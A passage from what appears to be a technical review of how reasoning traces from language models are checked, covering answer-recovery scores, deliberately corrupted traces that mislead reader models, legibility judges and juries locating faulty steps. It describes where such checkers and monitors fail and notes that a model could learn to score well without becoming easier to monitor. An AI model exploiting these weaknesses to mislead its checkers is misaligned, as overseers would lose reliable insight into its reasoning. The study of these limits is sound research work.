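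*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption about where traces come from and counts mistakes instead. The verifier judges traces one at a time, in any order, and an expert reveals the first faulty step after each judgment. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it places the first fault too late or misses it, and a completeness mistake if it places the fault too early. With a million candidates and both kinds of mistake allowed, a verifier can keep its total to 19 mistakes. If it may never make a soundness mistake, the worst case is 999,999 mistakes, because it must reject any step that even one remaining candidate rejects, and each false alarm may rule out only that candidate. Allowing a single soundness mistake reduces the limit to 1,413 mistakes in total.

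### Small error rates in long traces

Suppose a reader wrongly flags 2% of valid steps, and its judgements of different steps are independent. It accepts a sound 50-step trace only if it flags none of the steps, which has probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. It therefore rejects almost two thirds of such traces.

Now let one of the *n* steps be faulty. Write *f* for the false alarm rate per step and *d* for the chance that the reader flags the faulty step. The reader accepts the trace only if it misses the fault and raises no false alarm elsewhere, so it rejects the trace with probability

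1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Rejecting the trace is easier than finding the fault. To identify step *k* as the first faulty step, the reader must flag it and none of the steps before it, which happens with probability *d*(1 − *f*)ᵏ⁻¹. The table uses *f* = 2% and *d* = 80%.

| Steps in the trace | Sound trace accepted | Trace with one faulty step rejected | Fault correctly named, if it is the last step |
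|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| 50 | 36% | 93% | 30% |
| 200 | 2% | 99.6% | 1% |

The results in the third column improve as traces get longer only because the reader rejects nearly everything. If half of a set of 50-step traces are faulty, a rejection raises the probability of a fault from 50% to only 59%, while an acceptance lowers it to 17%. Reasoning models commonly produce traces of about 200 steps. To accept 90% of sound traces of that length, a reader could wrongly flag only about one valid step in 1,900.

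If the reader goes through the 50 steps twice and counts only the steps flagged both times, the false alarm rate per step falls to 0.04%, and the reader accepts 98% of sound traces. But the reader now rejects only 65% of traces with a faulty step. These figures assume that the two readings are independent, and a reader who misunderstood the problem the first time will probably misunderstand it again.

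A reader's judgements of the steps in a trace also depend on each other. Someone who has never seen the "round up" brackets will have trouble with every line that contains them, so some traces collect many false alarms and others none. A reader might raise false alarms on 2% of steps across many 50-step traces. If the false alarms all fall on the same 2% of traces, the reader accepts the other 98%. If each trace receives exactly one, the reader accepts none. Researchers therefore need to measure error rates on whole traces as well as on single steps.

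Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, show that limits on the error rates of separate checks can be multiplied even if the checks aren't independent, provided the limits hold at every check, whatever happened earlier in the review. In their model, a person asks a language model for details of its argument and checks each reply, rejecting the claim at the first failed check and accepting it after enough passes. An extra check lowers the chance of accepting a false claim but gives a true claim another chance to be rejected.

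In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a properly executed check passes a false claim at most 20% of the time. The person executes the first check correctly 98.5% of the time and each later one slightly less often because of fatigue. The review should accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. It meets both targets with two to eleven checks, but not with one or twelve. These rates are assumptions, since the study did not test people.

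Spot checks are weak when a single fault is enough to invalidate the claim. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who checks randomly chosen requirements of a conference schedule. If the schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, each random check has a 98% chance of missing the conflict. The organiser would need 114 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 10%, but only 50 checks to go through the whole list. The same arithmetic applies to a 50-step trace with one bad step.

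### What a measure has to state

Any measure of verifiability has to state the reader, the time available, the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Measuring the two rates requires testing the reader on both faulty and sound traces. A reader who accepts every trace is right 90% of the time when 90% of the traces are sound, but detects none of the faulty ones.

The reader matters because error rates depend on how hard the problem is for that reader. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model questioned another about its answers. Such a verifier may reject good arguments and miss flawed ones when it is near the limit of its competence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the accuracy gap between accepted and rejected answers collapsed. An error rate measured on school mathematics is therefore a poor guide to the same reader's performance on research problems.

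Time matters especially for human readers. Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds per solution, and the contractors might have found more errors in ten minutes. The study also shows why a measure should define what counts as a wrong trace. The contractors were told to judge the solution and not just its answer, but the researchers classified solutions as correct or incorrect by the answer. A contractor who rejected the sales-tax trace because of its invented tax would have followed the instructions but been counted as mistaken.

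*VeryTrace* (2026), which describes a system for checking traces step by step, reports both rates. On a set of grade-school mathematics solutions, the system wrongly accepted 9.7% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejected 11.4% of the sound ones, so its detection rate was about 90%. The share of its flags that are right depends on how common faults are. If 500 of 1,000 traces were faulty, the system would flag about 452 faulty and 57 sound traces, and 89% of its flags would be right. If only 50 were faulty, it would flag about 45 faulty and 108 sound traces, and 29% would be right.

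Whether 29% is good enough depends on what happens to flagged traces. Suppose the model revises every one. Let *R* be the share of flagged wrong traces that revision repairs, and *D* the share of flagged right traces that it damages. As *Detection Is Not Enough* points out, flagging helps only if the share of flagged traces that are wrong exceeds *D*/(*R* + *D*). At 29%, revision would have to repair wrong traces at least 2.4 times as often as it damages right ones.

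## Can another model reach the same answer from the trace?

Researchers can test a trace without human checkers by giving it to a second model and asking for the answer. If the second model reaches the first model's answer, they call this answer recovery. Nobody has to judge individual steps, and a program can compare the two answers. Several research groups use this test to measure verifiability or something close to it. But a model can recover an answer without checking any of the steps, so a match alone doesn't show that the steps can be checked.

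### Agreement between two models

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability*, define verifiability as agreement of this kind. For each question *q*, one model, the writer, produces a trace *t* and an answer. Another model, the reader, receives the question and the trace and gives its own answer. For a set *Q* of questions, the score is

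*V* = (100 / |*Q*|) × Σ 1[reader's answer given *q* and *t* = writer's answer],

where the sum runs over all the questions, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. *V* is therefore the percentage of questions on which the reader agrees with the writer. The correct answer does not appear in the formula. In the pens example, a writer that produces the three-pack trace and a reader that also gives the wrong answer of $27 earn a full point.

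The first version of the study, from February 2026, used four models to write traces: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4-reasoning. Ten small models read the traces on five benchmarks covering arithmetic, school science, commonsense knowledge and multi-step logic. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-R1 answered 94% of questions correctly, and the readers reached the same answer as it did 80% of the time. Phi-4-reasoning answered 81% correctly, but the readers matched its answer 88% of the time.

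Aggarwal and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau runs from −1 to 1, and its average across the benchmarks was 0.20. They concluded that accuracy leaderboards fail to capture how useful a model's reasoning is to others.

Four models are too few to support that conclusion. They form only six pairs, so swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes tau by 0.33. Even if the rankings were unrelated, 9 of the 24 possible orderings would give a tau of 0.33 or more, and one of those would be a perfect match. The five benchmarks add little because all compare the same four models. The low average also depends heavily on Phi-4-reasoning. Without it, the published scores of the other three models give an average tau of 0.73.

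The scores also depended on which model read the trace. On CommonsenseQA, the five larger readers agreed with Gemma 61% of the time. The five smaller ones agreed 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Both groups read traces from the same writer, so a low score may reflect a weak reader rather than an unclear trace.

### Copying and checking

Even a very high score is no evidence that a reader checked anything. Suppose a model writes 100 traces, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain an error that leads to a wrong answer. A reader gives the same answer as the writer if it accepts the trace and a different one if it rejects it. The table compares three invented readers.

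| Reader | Agreement with the writer | Faulty traces rejected | Sound traces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every conclusion | 100% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Checks the steps | 78% | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| Often misreads the notation | 78% | 2 of 20 | 20 of 80 |

The reader that copies every conclusion gets a perfect score and catches no errors. The other two have identical scores, although one catches nine times as many errors as the other. In general, if a share *w* of the traces is faulty, and the reader has detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, then

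agreement = (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *w*(1 − *d*).

A perfect checker has *d* = 1 and *f* = 0, so its agreement is 1 − *w*, or 80% in this example. A reader can score higher only by accepting faulty traces.

Two models can also agree without using the trace. If both can do school arithmetic, they will usually give the same answers, whatever the trace contains.

Aggarwal and colleagues added traces with errors in a revised version of their study, *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*. They kept agreement as their definition of verifiability and added two measures. Each reader first answers the questions alone. Correctability uses the questions that the reader got wrong:

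correctability = 100 × (wrong answers that become right with a sound trace) / (all wrong answers).

Deceptiveness uses the questions that the reader got right. The writer deliberately corrupts its own trace so that it leads to a wrong answer, and the reader tries again:

deceptiveness = 100 × (right answers that become wrong with a corrupted trace) / (all right answers).

The revised study paired four writers with seven readers on four of the benchmarks. These are the averages over all 28 pairs:

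| Benchmark | Agreement | Correctability | Deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 96.6% | 73.2% | 49.2% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 96.0% | 73.4% | 40.4% |
| ARC (school science) | 81.9% | 64.0% | 27.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% | 74.0% | 29.9% |

On GSM8K, readers agreed with the writer almost every time, but a corrupted trace made them abandon about half of the answers they had got right on their own. Readers agreed more often in arithmetic than in the other subjects, and corrupted traces also misled them more often there. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore warn developers who combine models against treating high agreement as a sign of quality, since a trace that reliably leads readers to right answers can also lead them to wrong ones.

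Corrupted traces misled Llama 3.1 70B more often than Phi-4 14B on all four benchmarks, although Llama is five times the size, so a larger reader was not necessarily harder to mislead. Memorisation of old benchmark questions does not explain the results. When Aggarwal and colleagues generated 250 new questions in the style of each benchmark, agreement ranged from 83.1% to 98.9% and deceptiveness from 20.8% to 50.1%.

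The deceptiveness figures are rough estimates of how often a plausible error would mislead a reader. Human annotators examined a sample of the corrupted traces, and 24.5% of the 925 on which they all agreed were incoherent. A reader may easily dismiss an incoherent trace, or it may answer wrongly because it is confused rather than persuaded. DeepSeek-R1 often declined to corrupt its reasoning and returned a correct trace, which lowers the averages. On GSM8K, the most and least deceptive writers differed by 66 percentage points. The amount of evidence also varies between readers, because Gemma 2 2B could solve only 40 of the GSM8K questions alone, while Phi-4 14B could solve 456.

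The readers in this experiment answered questions and did not give verdicts on the steps. A model told to look for mistakes might do better. But the experiment shows that a model given a trace often fails to check it unprompted, even when the model can solve the problem.

### Traces that give the answer away

The sound traces in the revised study ended by stating the answer, and Aggarwal and colleagues do not describe removing it. A reader could therefore have reached 96.6% agreement on GSM8K largely by copying the last line, without following the argument. The comparison with the corrupted traces is uneven because those were supposed to leave the answer out.

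*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of answer recovery is copying. The researchers gave traces from three stronger models (the writers) to four weaker ones (the readers). On its own, the weakest reader, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 16% of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, while the writers solved between 70% and 84%. With complete traces, the readers' accuracy on AIME was on average within 0.17 percentage points of the writers'. Such a small model probably could not check competition mathematics that well.

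To find out what the readers were using, Cheng and colleagues divided each trace into ten parts and gave the readers the first part, then the first two, and so on. They compared the point at which a reader first gave the right answer with the point at which that answer first appeared in the trace. On AIME, when readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of the first correct answers came when the answer was already in the text. Any appearance of the right number counted, so some may have been coincidences. When readers could continue the reasoning before answering, 88% of the first correct answers came before the answer had appeared.

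Copying mattered less on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions that require specialist knowledge, 64% of first successes under immediate answering came before the trace had stated the answer. The readers could often rely on what they already knew. On ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles that involve matching several people with attributes such as houses and pets, only 40% of first successes came before the full solution had appeared, and readers had seen, on average, 83% of its parts by the time they first succeeded. Searching only for the complete answer would have missed most of this leakage.

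One remedy is to delete the answer from the trace. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) had a separate model remove explicit statements of the answer from each trace before giving it to another model. They tested 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which require calculating a clinical value from a patient's notes. Sharing a trace raised the rate at which pairs of models gave the same answer from 25% to as much as 66%. The traces therefore contained information that guided the models even without a stated answer.

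A trace could also lead the model reading it to a wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45% of the MedCalc-Bench questions correctly when given an empty trace, but only 24% when given traces from a small Nvidia model that was right 14% of the time. Pal and colleagues also found that pairs of models often converged on the same wrong answer. In another experiment, they trained a small DeepSeek model by reinforcement learning and gave its traces to five readers. Agreement between the readers rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy barely changed, from 30% to 29%.

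Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate traces. The participants tended to rate the kinds of traces that produced more agreement between models higher. This is weak evidence about human readers, because the study compared only four kinds of traces and the participants rated the traces' clarity without having to find errors. Many lacked the medical expertise to solve the problems.

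### Sufficiency of Reasoning

Yu and colleagues also remove the answer, but they then ask whether the rest of the trace can stand alone. Their Sufficiency of Reasoning score, or SR, compares two replies from a verifier, in most of their experiments OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Let *t′* be the trace after a program has deleted every exact match of the writer's answer. The verifier reads *t′* once with the question *q* and once without it. Writing *ŷ* for its reply,

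SR(*q*, *t*) = 1 if *ŷ*(*q*, *t′*) = *ŷ*(*t′*), and 0 otherwise.

The idea comes from conditional independence in probability theory. If the trace contains everything needed to determine the answer, also seeing the question should not change the reader's conclusion. The instructions tell the verifier to follow the trace exactly, use no outside knowledge and report if it cannot reach an answer. Yu and colleagues developed the score to study how outcome rewards affect a model's reasoning.

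The four-pack trace passes easily. Deleting "36" leaves "4 × $9 =", and the verifier can finish the multiplication with or without the question. A trace that gives only a vague plan should fail. One of the study's sudoku traces restates the rules and includes a plan to deduce the missing numbers, but contains no deductions, so a verifier can't get a completed grid from it.

However, a good trace can score low because it relies on the question. Suppose a model writes, "Three packs are too few and four are enough, so the total is four times the price of a pack." Anyone who has the question can check this in seconds and arrive at $36. Without the question, the verifier doesn't have the price, so its two replies differ and the trace scores 0. The score measures whether the trace is self-contained, which people checking a model's work don't need because they almost always have the question.

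Yu and colleagues argue that a low score reliably identifies vague reasoning. The example above is an exception, though exceptions may be rare in their tasks. Many of their tasks require the model to transform a grid of numbers step by step, and a complete trace would normally include the grid after each step. When a problem includes a long document or many facts, a good trace is more likely to refer back to the question than to repeat it.

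Conversely, a model can raise its score by copying the question into the trace, because a verifier that disobeys its instructions can then solve the problem itself both times. Yu and colleagues prevent this with a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question, but this version increases the penalty for relying on the question. A careful solution often begins by listing the given facts, and later steps may make no sense without that list.

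The SR formula doesn't include the correct answer, and it uses the writer's answer only to clean the trace. Read literally, the formula gives full marks if the verifier reports twice that it found no answer. Yu and colleagues treat scores near 0 as a sign of an uninformative trace, so they presumably count such replies as failures, but the formula doesn't include this rule. They also describe the score as permissive, because a trace can score well without containing every necessary step.

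A trace can also earn it with invalid steps. One problem in the study asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), the first two of which lie outside the region. This triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also gives an area of 4.5. Like the sales-tax trace, this one reaches the right answer by coincidence, and a verifier that follows its steps as written will reach the same answer. Yu and colleagues print the trace as an example of the longer and more detailed reasoning that training produced.

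The choice of verifier made little difference in the study, where scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.97. But these are similar models from one company, and Yu and colleagues recommend using a very strong verifier, so the result does not extend to weak models or people. A strong verifier may also fill gaps in a trace that would stop other readers.

### Transfer utility

A complete trace usually contains its answer, so another model can copy it. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by stopping the trace early and letting the other model finish it. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* that the first 20% of a stronger model's trace could be enough for a weaker model to solve competition problems it had failed before. This worked even between models from different companies, such as when Qwen3-0.6B continued traces from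 GPT-OSS-20B.

Partial traces can also expose guesses. Bachmann and colleagues estimated a model's chance of success at each point in its own trace by having it finish the problem 128 times from there. For 20% of the successful traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B on 2024 AIME problems, this chance stayed near zero until the very end, then rose sharply. The researchers read such traces and found that the model had usually guessed, sometimes explicitly. A reader could recover the right answer from the complete trace, but the first 80% would not help.

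Roytburg and colleagues turned the approach into a measure called transfer utility. They use it to estimate "weak-to-strong legibility", which is how easily a weaker model can use a stronger model's reasoning. They take only traces that led to the right answer and have a weak model finish the problem from the first few sentences, then repeat this with three more sentences each time until the weak model has the whole trace.

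Let μ(*x*) be the share of attempts that succeed when the weak models have seen the first *x*% of the trace, averaged over traces and over the weak models. First-order transfer utility is the mean of this success rate along the whole trace:

FOTU = (1 / |*X*|) × Σ μ(*x*), with *X* = {2, 4, …, 100}.

For example, suppose researchers test the weak models after each quarter of the trace, and the models succeed 20%, 40%, 60% and 100% of the time. The score is the average, 55%. If the trace contains nothing useful until the last line, the success rates might be 20%, 20%, 20% and 100%, which gives 40%. The formula doesn't subtract what the weak models could solve without any trace, so scores also depend on how easy the problems are for those models.

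Roytburg and colleagues added two measures. Second-order transfer utility is the entropy of the points at which the weak model first succeeds, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is higher the more evenly these points are spread along the traces. The regression rate is how often three more sentences of a trace turn the weak model's right answer into a wrong one.

The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 open models on three question sets: MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and LSAT (logic questions from the American law school admission test). On MATH, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy, 96%, but a transfer utility of only 34.7%. Kimi K2 was almost as accurate, at 93%, and had a transfer utility of 60.0%. GPT-OSS-120B's traces were much shorter, averaging 581 tokens against 2,164 for Kimi K2, so they gave the weak models less to build on.

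Roytburg and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.35 between accuracy and transfer utility. They conclude that current training methods produce traces that work for strong models but are hard for weaker ones to learn from. Their figures support a weaker claim, because the correlation of −0.35 pools all 36 combinations of model and question set. When calculated for each question set using the published scores, the correlations are −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on LSAT. With 12 models, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

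Much of the pooled result comes from differences between the question sets. The 12 models averaged 83% accuracy on MATH and 50% on GPQA, while transfer utility averaged 45% on MATH and 55% on GPQA. This is probably because GPQA is multiple-choice, so a weak model can score points by guessing, whereas a guess on MATH almost always fails. Roytburg and colleagues also stopped every model after 8,192 tokens, which may have reduced the measured accuracy of models that write long traces, and those traces tended to have higher transfer utility. There is good evidence that an accurate model can write traces that weak models find hard to use, as GPT-OSS-120B did, but not that greater accuracy generally makes traces harder to use.

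The measure ranked the 12 models similarly whether the reader was Phi-3-Mini, Llama-3.2-1B or the somewhat stronger OLMo-3-7B, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 across the pairs of readers and question sets. Adjusting for trace length changed the rankings, but they remained broadly similar (rank correlation 0.73). Roytburg and colleagues left the answers in the traces, so they also tested whether early answers explained the scores. A trace's transfer utility correlated only weakly with the point where the right answer first appeared, from −0.12 on MATH to −0.27 on LSAT, so leaked answers seem to explain only a small part of the differences in scores.

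### From finishing a trace to finding its errors

Transfer utility uses only traces with right answers, so it can't show by itself whether a reader would notice a mistake. Roytburg and colleagues tested this separately by giving weak models complete traces, some of them faulty, and asking for a one-word verdict on whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some faulty traces came from problems that most of the 12 models had failed. For others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted an error into a sound trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

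The researchers then asked whether traces from writers with higher transfer utility were easier to check. The table shows the rank correlations across writers with Phi-3-Mini as the checker.

| Questions and type of error | Correlation with share of flags that are right | Correlation with detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, inserted | +0.90 | +0.62 |
| MATH, natural | +0.87 | +0.71 |
| LSAT, inserted | +0.82 | −0.32 |
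| LSAT, natural | +0.66 | +0.59 |
| GPQA, inserted | +0.77 | −0.36 |
| GPQA, natural | −0.31 | −0.69 |

In mathematics, traces that helped Phi-3-Mini finish a problem were also easier for it to check. Phi-3-Mini caught 73% of Kimi K2's natural errors but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Part of the gap may arise because the two models did not fail on exactly the same problems. Inserted errors largely avoid this difficulty, and the rates for those were closer, at 88% for Kimi K2 and 77% for GPT-OSS-120B.

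The link was weaker in logic. On LSAT questions with inserted errors, higher transfer utility was associated with fewer mistaken flags but not with a higher detection rate. The link disappeared in science, where the only strong positive correlation on GPQA fell from +0.77 to −0.09 after the researchers adjusted for trace length.

The result also varied with the reader. Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model, could use the detailed traces to finish problems, and its success rates ranked the writers much as Phi-3-Mini's did. But when it checked MATH traces with inserted errors, it tended to miss more errors in the work of the writers that had helped it most (the correlation between transfer utility and detection rate was −0.75).

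Kimi K2's science traces are the clearest case of a model being able to reach an answer from a trace without being able to check it. They had the second-highest transfer utility of any model's traces on GPQA, 67.1%, yet Phi-3-Mini did not flag any of the naturally faulty ones. Roytburg and colleagues attribute the failure on science questions to missing knowledge. A weak model can check a line of algebra by redoing it, but if a trace relies on a chemistry fact the model doesn't know, the model can use that fact to reach an answer without being able to tell whether the fact is true.

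## How well do model judges rate traces and find faulty steps?

Researchers use model judges to rate how easily a reader could follow a trace and to find errors in it. Judges have given almost every trace from leading models top marks for readability, but they miss many errors in hard mathematics.

### Ratings of legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind get their legibility and coverage scores from a prompt that any capable model can use to rate traces on a scale from 0 to 4. The model rates legibility by how much of the trace would make sense to a typical person who speaks the language of the question and has no help. A 0 means the trace is gibberish or in the wrong language, a 2 means only parts make sense, and a 4 means everything does. The model rates coverage from the point of view of the person who set the task, and a 2 means several important steps are missing.

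The prompt includes examples about a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, whose hypotenuse is 5. A trace that only computes √25 = 5 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't show where the 25 comes from. Writing out √(3² + 4²) = √(9 + 16) = √25 = 5 raises coverage to 3, and naming the Pythagorean theorem raises it to 4. In another example, the model gives this full derivation in its trace, then rejects it, uses an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and gets 2.92. Its final answer is still 5, and the trace gets full marks on both scales. Emmons and colleagues don't deduct points for false steps because they want to know whether a person could see the model's reasoning, good or bad.

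They developed the prompt on versions of one trace about balancing a chemical reaction, which they had edited by hand to replace explanations with flowery nonsense or delete parts of the derivation. The judge's final scores matched their own, but they had revised the prompt using these same cases. Their later test on automatically damaged traces is better evidence, and the scores fell there as they should.

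They then rated five models on hard questions, including Humanity's Last Exam and AIME. The table shows the average scores as percentages of the maximum, first with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and then with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model that wrote the traces | Legibility (Pro) | Coverage (Pro) | Legibility (Flash) | Coverage (Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
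| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 94.0 |

The few low marks were understandable, since DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, and Qwen3's traces sometimes contained a hidden guess at a crucial step or a result supposedly remembered from a textbook.

Emmons and colleagues used the second judge to test whether Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured its own traces. The scores barely changed, but both judges are Google models, so the comparison can't rule out that they favour Google models in general. Changing the judge moved Qwen3's legibility score by 3.7 points, more than the gap between any two models under the Pro judge. The ratings could therefore show a large drop in readability, but they are too close together to rank these models.

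The study covers only problems that the models solved, because a problem that is too hard for a model may be enough to make its trace confused. The scores therefore give little information about the traces that a checker most needs to reject. The study also did not test models that try to hide their reasoning. The judge decides which steps are obvious enough to skip, so a strong judge may give a full score for coverage to a trace with gaps that a person could not fill. Emmons and colleagues advise developers not to train models on the scores, since a model might learn to get high scores without becoming easier to monitor.

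### What can be wrong with a step

To test whether a judge finds errors, researchers need traces in which people have already marked them. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a collection of such traces from answers to general-knowledge questions. Annotators decided whether each step was relevant to the question, then whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They compared facts with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia, and marked an inference as correct if it followed from the question and the earlier steps.

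These labels separate errors that a single verdict would mix together. In one example, the trace gives populations of 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and its conclusion is that Texas has more people. The inference from these numbers is correct, but the figure for Texas is false. A reader who doesn't know the states' populations could confirm the inference and still accept a wrong answer.

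In the main part of the collection, 77.3% of the 1,002 traces contained a statement that the evidence did not fully support, and 18.5% contained an invalid inference. But 21 of the 40 unsupported statements that Jacovi and colleagues examined were true, and the search had usually returned paragraphs that were off topic or needed further knowledge to apply.

Human annotators often disagreed about the labels. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences, below the 0.89 that Lee and colleagues reported for sorting steps by type. Jacovi and colleagues moved 18% of the traces to a separate set because at least one step in each had no label that three of the five annotators agreed on. The language models they tested as judges, which are now long out of date, tended to call every inference correct.

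*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a successor, avoids the search problem by giving the documents to the model that writes the trace. It calls a step "faithful" if the documents state or imply it, which differs from the meaning of faithfulness used here. Its human annotators agreed much better (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.5 out of 100 at separating supported from unsupported steps, and GPT-5.4 scored 78.5. The test is hard because Pham and colleagues deliberately chose traces on which three other model judges had disagreed.

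Of the test traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. When the prompt listed the kinds of error to look for, Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 68.8 to 77.5, so some missed errors come from vague instructions rather than a lack of ability.

### Locating the first faulty step

Many tests in mathematics involve finding the first faulty step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that later steps inherit the error, which makes it unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct.

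ProcessBench, from 2024, is the best-known test of this kind. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes its score. Let *a* be the share of faulty traces in which the judge names exactly the first faulty step, and *b* the share of sound traces that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

A judge that accepts everything has *b* = 1 but *a* = 0, so it scores 0.

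High scores on ProcessBench did not carry over to harder problems. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written to recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof rather than a number. Experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. A 72-billion-parameter model trained to check steps scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on these solutions, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

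GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7. Its score rose to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues had it judge every step and took the first step it rejected as its answer. Several weaker judges did worse under that procedure. Giving a judge more time to reason helped, but taking a majority vote over many quick readings did not.

The newest results on these solutions are in *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which scored verdicts on all steps instead of the first faulty one. This task is easier because the experts had marked every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a judge that finds the first error can easily find others. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as the 85.8 GPT-5 scored a year earlier. With the longer prompt from the paper's other experiments, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7. Companies have since released stronger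 models, which may do better.

Wang and colleagues also combined judges into juries. Each judge lists the faults it finds, with step numbers, and the judges then take turns arguing about them. A moderator model, which sees the discussion but not the trace, decides which judge speaks next and writes the verdict. The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Judge | Detection rate for faulty steps | False alarm rate for sound steps |
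|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 63% | 10% |
| Five small and medium open models | 77% | 15% |
| Opus 4.6 and three other models, without GPT-5.4 | 78% | 15% |
| The same four with GPT-5.4 | 87% | 18% |

The juries found more errors but raised more false alarms. If false alarms were independent, a jury with a rate of 18% per step would reject about five out of six sound nine-step solutions. The false alarms probably cluster in a few solutions. GPT-5 scored 89.5 at judging whole solutions in the 2025 test, which would be almost impossible if its false alarms were spread evenly.

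The judges in a jury did not have to be different models. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 as a jury, while the best single copy scored 69.3. Judging all 200 solutions this way cost $12.35, compared with $79.13 for Opus 4.6 alone. Most of the gain came from pooling the judges' lists of flagged steps. Counting every step that any judge had flagged worked almost as well as a debate, and in two of six juries it worked better. A majority vote cut the detection rate to between 38% and 63%, because the judges often flagged different steps.

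Wang and colleagues then ran a jury on 1,920 traces that an Nvidia model had written for the 2026 AIME. The jury flagged 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with right answers. No one checked how many of those 505 contained a real mistake, though some probably did.

Even so, the flags were useful. When the model retried the flagged problems with the jury's comments, it corrected 181 wrong answers and changed 18 right ones to wrong, raising overall accuracy from 80.0% to 88.5%. By the formula in *Detection Is Not Enough*, revision at those rates raises accuracy whenever more than 7% of flagged traces are wrong, and here 42% were. Part of the gain may come from the second attempt itself. When the model was told only which steps were suspect, accuracy rose to 86.2%, so the written comments added about two points.

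Human experts graded proofs better than models in at least one recent comparison. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad and had experts and 20 models grade them from 0 to 7. Two experts agreed with each other more closely than any model did with the expert grades. But the experts gave the same grade only 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time, so a judge that matched every official grade would be reproducing some arbitrary decisions.

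Outside mathematics, locating a fault can be harder still. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for finding the step that caused an AI agent to fail. Agents take actions, such as running programs, so the record of a run includes events as well as reasoning. On 126 failed runs, the best method identified the right step 45.2% of the time, compared with 11.9% for random guessing.

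### Common faults of judges

When judges fail, they mostly accept steps they should reject. In Pandit and colleagues' study, the share of errors caught fell towards zero as the judges got weaker, while the share of correct steps accepted rose towards 100%. One of the stronger open judges, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a step that the human experts rejected, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere.

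In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, some judges identified a fatal mistake and still gave generous partial credit. Others missed the problem entirely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 out of 1 to a graph theory proof that never dealt with the necessary assumption that the graph is connected, an omission GPT-5.2 Pro caught.

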